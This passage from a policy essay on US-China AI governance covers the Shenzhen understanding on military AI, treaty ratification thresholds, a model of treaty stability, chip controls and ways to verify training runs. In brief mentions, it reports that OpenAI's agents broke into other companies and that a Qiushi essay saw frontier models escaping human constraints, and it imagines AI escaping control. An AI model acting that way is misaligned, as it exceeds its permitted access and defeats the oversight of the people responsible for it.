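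Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, a longer Chinese-language account by 杨 and 王 (2026), says Trump named "super intelligence", along with farm products and energy, as a field for more cooperation. The same day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting that he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

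After the trip, Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, and not to let it carry out major military actions autonomously. He added that this had "nothing to do with competition", and that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The understanding extends a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

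This promise is weak evidence that either country would accept a slowdown. A government has its own reasons not to let software start a war, so it gives up little by promising not to. On chips, where restraint would mean giving up more, the two governments moved further apart. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. The dispute over export controls was still unresolved when the leaders parted, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

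Chinese texts call for technological leadership but also warn of AI's dangers. The latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. A 2021 position paper warned that military AI could worsen miscalculation and upset strategic stability. In November 2026, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

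Chinese leaders have therefore spoken more readily than Trump about keeping AI under control, but they do not offer to slow down in any of these texts. American officials have reason to discount calls for coordination from a country that is behind, because it would gain if its rival slowed down, whatever it planned to do itself. The *Qiushi* essay is harder to dismiss, because the journal's main readers are party officials, and the party would not need to frighten its own officials to influence Washington.

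### How treaties gain members and keep them

A treaty usually works like the conditional pledges described earlier, except that it is binding under international law. A state that ratifies it is not bound until enough others have ratified too, and negotiators have set very different thresholds for this.

| Treaty | Must ratify before it takes effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer (1987) | 11 parties with two thirds of world consumption in 1986 | In force since 1989 |
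| Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases (1997) | 55 parties, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | In force since 2005 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | 44 named states | Not in force |

Kyoto's 55% emissions threshold gave Russia great bargaining power after the United States rejected the protocol in 2001. The United States had produced about 36% of the industrialised countries' emissions, which left about 64% among the rest. Russia's share was 17%, so the others could not reach 55% without it. Russia ratified in 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

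Any one of 44 states that had nuclear reactors when diplomats negotiated the nuclear test ban can keep it from taking effect by not ratifying it. Even if each were 95% likely to ratify, independently of the others, the chance of getting all 44 would be about 10%. After thirty years, nine ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

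If an AI treaty copied Kyoto but counted shares of computing power, it could take effect without China. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power as China. If the two countries had all of it between them, the United States alone could meet even a 90% threshold. The treaty would have to name both countries as required ratifiers, as the test ban does with 44 countries, though managing two possible vetoes would be much easier.

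A treaty must also keep the states that join, since any of them can leave. The economist Scott Barrett, who ran the Magdeburg experiment with Dannenberg, asked in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) which treaties would survive when no one can force a state to stay. Whether a treaty survives depends on how the remaining members react when one leaves.

A simple version of his model has ten identical states. Each unit of restraint by any state gives every state a benefit of 1, and a state that restrains itself by *x* units loses *x*²/2. A state outside the treaty chooses 1 unit. In a treaty with *k* members, each member chooses *k* units because it counts the benefit to all *k* members. If a member leaves, each remaining member cuts its own restraint by one unit.

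| Members | What each member gets | What a member would get by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

With no treaty, each of the ten states gets a payoff of 9.5. All ten would do far better if they cooperated, but in a treaty of four or more, each member gains by leaving, because it still benefits from the others' restraint. The largest stable treaty has three members, however many states there are.

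This is bad news for climate policy, where dozens of countries matter, but more encouraging for AI. If only the United States and China can advance the frontier, a treaty needs only two members, and a country that left would lose the benefit of the other's restraint. However, Barrett assumes that states keep their promises while they are members, so his result does not cover secret cheating. A long slowdown could also let a third country catch up, and the treaty would then need more members.

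The Montreal Protocol kept a large membership partly by barring its members from trading the controlled chemicals, and later some products containing them, with countries outside it. Suppose that joining a treaty costs each of ten states 8 units more than staying out, before counting lost trade, and that members stop trading with outsiders. Each lost trading partner costs a state 2 units. If *k* of the other nine have joined, joining costs the tenth 8 + 2(9 − *k*), and staying out costs it 2*k*. Joining is cheaper only if *k* is at least 7, so no state wants to join early. If the treaty takes effect only once eight states have joined, no state bears the costs of membership until at least seven others do too.

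In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett credited these trade measures with much of the protocol's success. The protocol also had advantages that an AI treaty would lack. Industry soon found substitutes for the chemicals, and richer members paid poorer ones to switch. No substitute would give a government the military and economic benefits it expects from more advanced AI.

The obvious trade measure for AI is to withhold chips, but that threat works only on a country that still has access to lose, and American rules already keep China from buying anything better than Nvidia's second-tier H200. Threatening to withhold the H200 may give little leverage either, since Bessent reports a "paucity" of Chinese orders for it as China builds its own supply. He thinks China is probably many years behind, and if so, relaxing the controls would still be a valuable offer, though its value will fall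 as Chinese chips improve.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never sign an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual one. At Davos, Amodei instead hoped that denying China chips would leave only American developers to coordinate. Export controls can serve either purpose, but a government can bargain with them only if it is willing to lift them.

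### What inspectors could check

Whether RAND's condition for lasting restraint is met depends on how soon each country would notice a breach. Physical things, such as chips, are the easiest to check. Most of the best AI chips come from a handful of factories, which depend on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A treaty could require manufacturers to register every chip and owners to report where it is. Inspectors would still have to find chips smuggled earlier, and they would need access to the factories in China that make the country's own chips.

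Data centres are harder to move than chips, and the largest use as much electricity as a city, so satellites and power records can reveal them. A smaller one might escape notice. Ten thousand H200 chips, with cooling and other equipment, would draw roughly 14 megawatts, which is ordinary for an industrial site. Running at 40% of their maximum speed, they would take about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount of training at which California's SB 53 begins to apply to a model. If better methods cut the required computing to a third each year, then a year later the same site could match that model in about 97 days, and a year after that in 32 days. Governments would therefore need to tighten any limit on the size of training runs regularly.

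Inspectors would also have to know what the chips in a declared data centre were doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and that the developer keep a full record of the training run. Inspectors could then repeat small parts of the run to check that the recorded training produced the snapshots. They would also check that the declared runs accounted for the chips' time. The scheme relies on software inside the chips, which each country would suspect the other of altering.

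| What a treaty might limit | What inspectors could check | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of advanced chips | Factory output, sales, counts on site | Smuggled chips, undeclared factories |
| Large training runs | Power use, site visits, records from chips | Small hidden sites, work split among many sites |
| Speed of AI-driven research | Share of declared computing that goes to research | Better algorithms, and how much AI contributed to them |
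| Dangerous uses | Tests of released models | Secret military systems |

The speed of AI-driven research would be the hardest thing to verify, because a better training method can fit in a short file. Even after working inside Anthropic, METR could not publish most of its best evidence on that speed, and a Chinese inspector would get less access.

China and the United States would both resist intrusive checks. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a 2026 paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. It adds that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home if it chose. Methods that confirm a fact about a training run without revealing the model might meet China's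 objection, but they would not give the United States a reason to join a treaty.

States can build the tools to verify a treaty before it takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never taken effect, but its organisation runs a worldwide network of seismic and other monitoring stations. The network has detected every nuclear test that North Korea has announced. The employees who signed the July statement wanted the US government to support similar groundwork for AI.

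### From banned uses to a speed limit

Dario Amodei has proposed a graded series of agreements between states, from bans on certain uses of AI, through shared testing, to a speed limit on AI's self-improvement. The understanding in Shenzhen about military decisions resembles a ban of the first kind, and Bessent's hope of exchanging testing methods is a modest step towards shared testing. Neither government has publicly discussed a speed limit with the other.

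Starting with easy agreements, like the small payments Schelling described, lets each side test the other while risking little. But keeping an easy promise is poor evidence that a country will keep a hard one. A country gains almost nothing by secretly letting AI launch missiles, whereas it could gain a decisive lead by secretly exceeding a limit on the speed of AI development. Shared testing is better preparation for such a limit, because the same experts and some of the same equipment could later help verify it.

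Governments may also have too little time to take the steps in order. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, limited long-range missiles in 1972 and agreed to regular on-site inspections only in 1987. If AI surpasses people as soon as Amodei expects, governments would have to negotiate the speed limit now, alongside the easier agreements.

A speed limit would also preserve the leader's advantage, which is why Salib expects China to refuse a one-sided deal. In RAND's model, sharing the winner's gains could partly solve this problem. In the earlier example, being first was worth 100 and being second 40. If the countries agreed that the winner would give the loser 15, being first would be worth 85 and being second 55. The gain from accelerating would fall from 12 to 6. With a shared cost of 10, that would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, even though the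 two countries' combined winnings would stay the same. But the winner would have to keep its promise after winning, when the loser would have little power to enforce it.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, proposes starting with the hardest step, the American pause described earlier. A pause would show more resolve than an agreement on banned uses, but it would use up some of the American lead before China had promised anything.

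To last until 2040, an agreement would have to hold for about 14 years and survive at least three American presidential elections. With a 5% chance each year that one side withdraws, it would have a 49% chance of lasting that long. At 10% a year, the chance would be 23%. States do leave arms treaties that no longer suit them. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences after giving the required six months' notice. Under an AI treaty, six months might be long enough to respond or far too long to wait, depending on how quickly each country could restart AI development.

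Other proposals are less ambitious. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States can benefit from working with China on safety without trusting it, sharing frontier models or slowing its own development. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants talks to seek agreements that would constrain China's AI development and place "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* disputes that goal. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, favours a pact that would not depend on trust, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

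A pact like Wagman's requires the two countries to agree on what counts as a warning sign, and experiments suggest that restraint is fragile when nobody knows where danger begins. An agreed line might help even if it is arbitrary, as long as each country can see when the other crosses it and is willing to respond.

### Whether it will take a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that any of these designs will succeed in ordinary times. In March 2026, they argued that rapid progress on global AI governance may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too severe to ignore, perhaps after AI causes a financial collapse or escapes human control. They want governments to prepare for such a crisis by drafting treaty texts, giving safety institutes the authority to act and building technical means to shut models down.

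They support the argument with three cases. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments created the Financial Stability Board and agreed on the Basel III rules, which made banks hold more capital. After the WannaCry attack of 2017, in which malicious software locked computers around the world, governments strengthened national cybersecurity authorities and clarified which state behaviour they considered unacceptable. They present the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning. They conclude that responses work best when institutions, experts and monitoring systems already exist.

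The financial crisis fits this well, because the committee that wrote Basel III had been meeting since the 1970s. WannaCry fits less well. A month after the attack, a United Nations group of experts on cybersecurity failed to agree on a report, and no binding treaty followed. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025, more than five years after COVID-19 appeared, and left an important part for later. Of the three crises, only the financial crisis led fairly quickly to strong international rules, and those rules covered banks, where no government expected weaker rules to give it a military advantage.

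The paper also mentions Chernobyl, which is a closer precedent for AI in 2026. Five months after the reactor exploded in April 1986, governments adopted a convention requiring them to notify one another of nuclear accidents. They didn't adopt a general convention on reactor safety until 1994. Likewise, two months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The timing doesn't prove that the incidents led to the agreement, but governments seem to find it much easier to promise to warn one another than to accept limits.

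A crisis might also come too late to help. Suppose that each serious incident has a 10% chance of being an irreversible catastrophe, and that each one that isn't has a 10% chance of leading to a binding treaty. The treaty then comes before the catastrophe only 47% of the time. If better preparation raised the chance of a treaty after each lesser incident to 30%, that figure would rise to 73%. This supports the paper's call for preparation, but the catastrophe would still come first 27% of the time.

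Some crises make rivals race harder. Two weeks after the United States destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945, Stalin created a special committee to speed up the Soviet bomb project. A year later, American and Soviet diplomats were deadlocked over a plan for international control of atomic energy, partly because neither side would be the first to give up its advantage or its ambitions. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 led the United States to spend more on missiles and space.

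An AI disaster could have either effect, depending on whom people blame. If a developer lost control of its own model, both governments might see a common danger. If Americans believed that a Chinese model had attacked their power grid, they would probably demand a faster American programme. Bessent already cites cyberattacks with Chinese models as a reason to stay ahead. The new channel may matter most in the first hours after such an incident, because neither government is likely to accept limits until they agree on whose AI caused it and whether anyone intended it.
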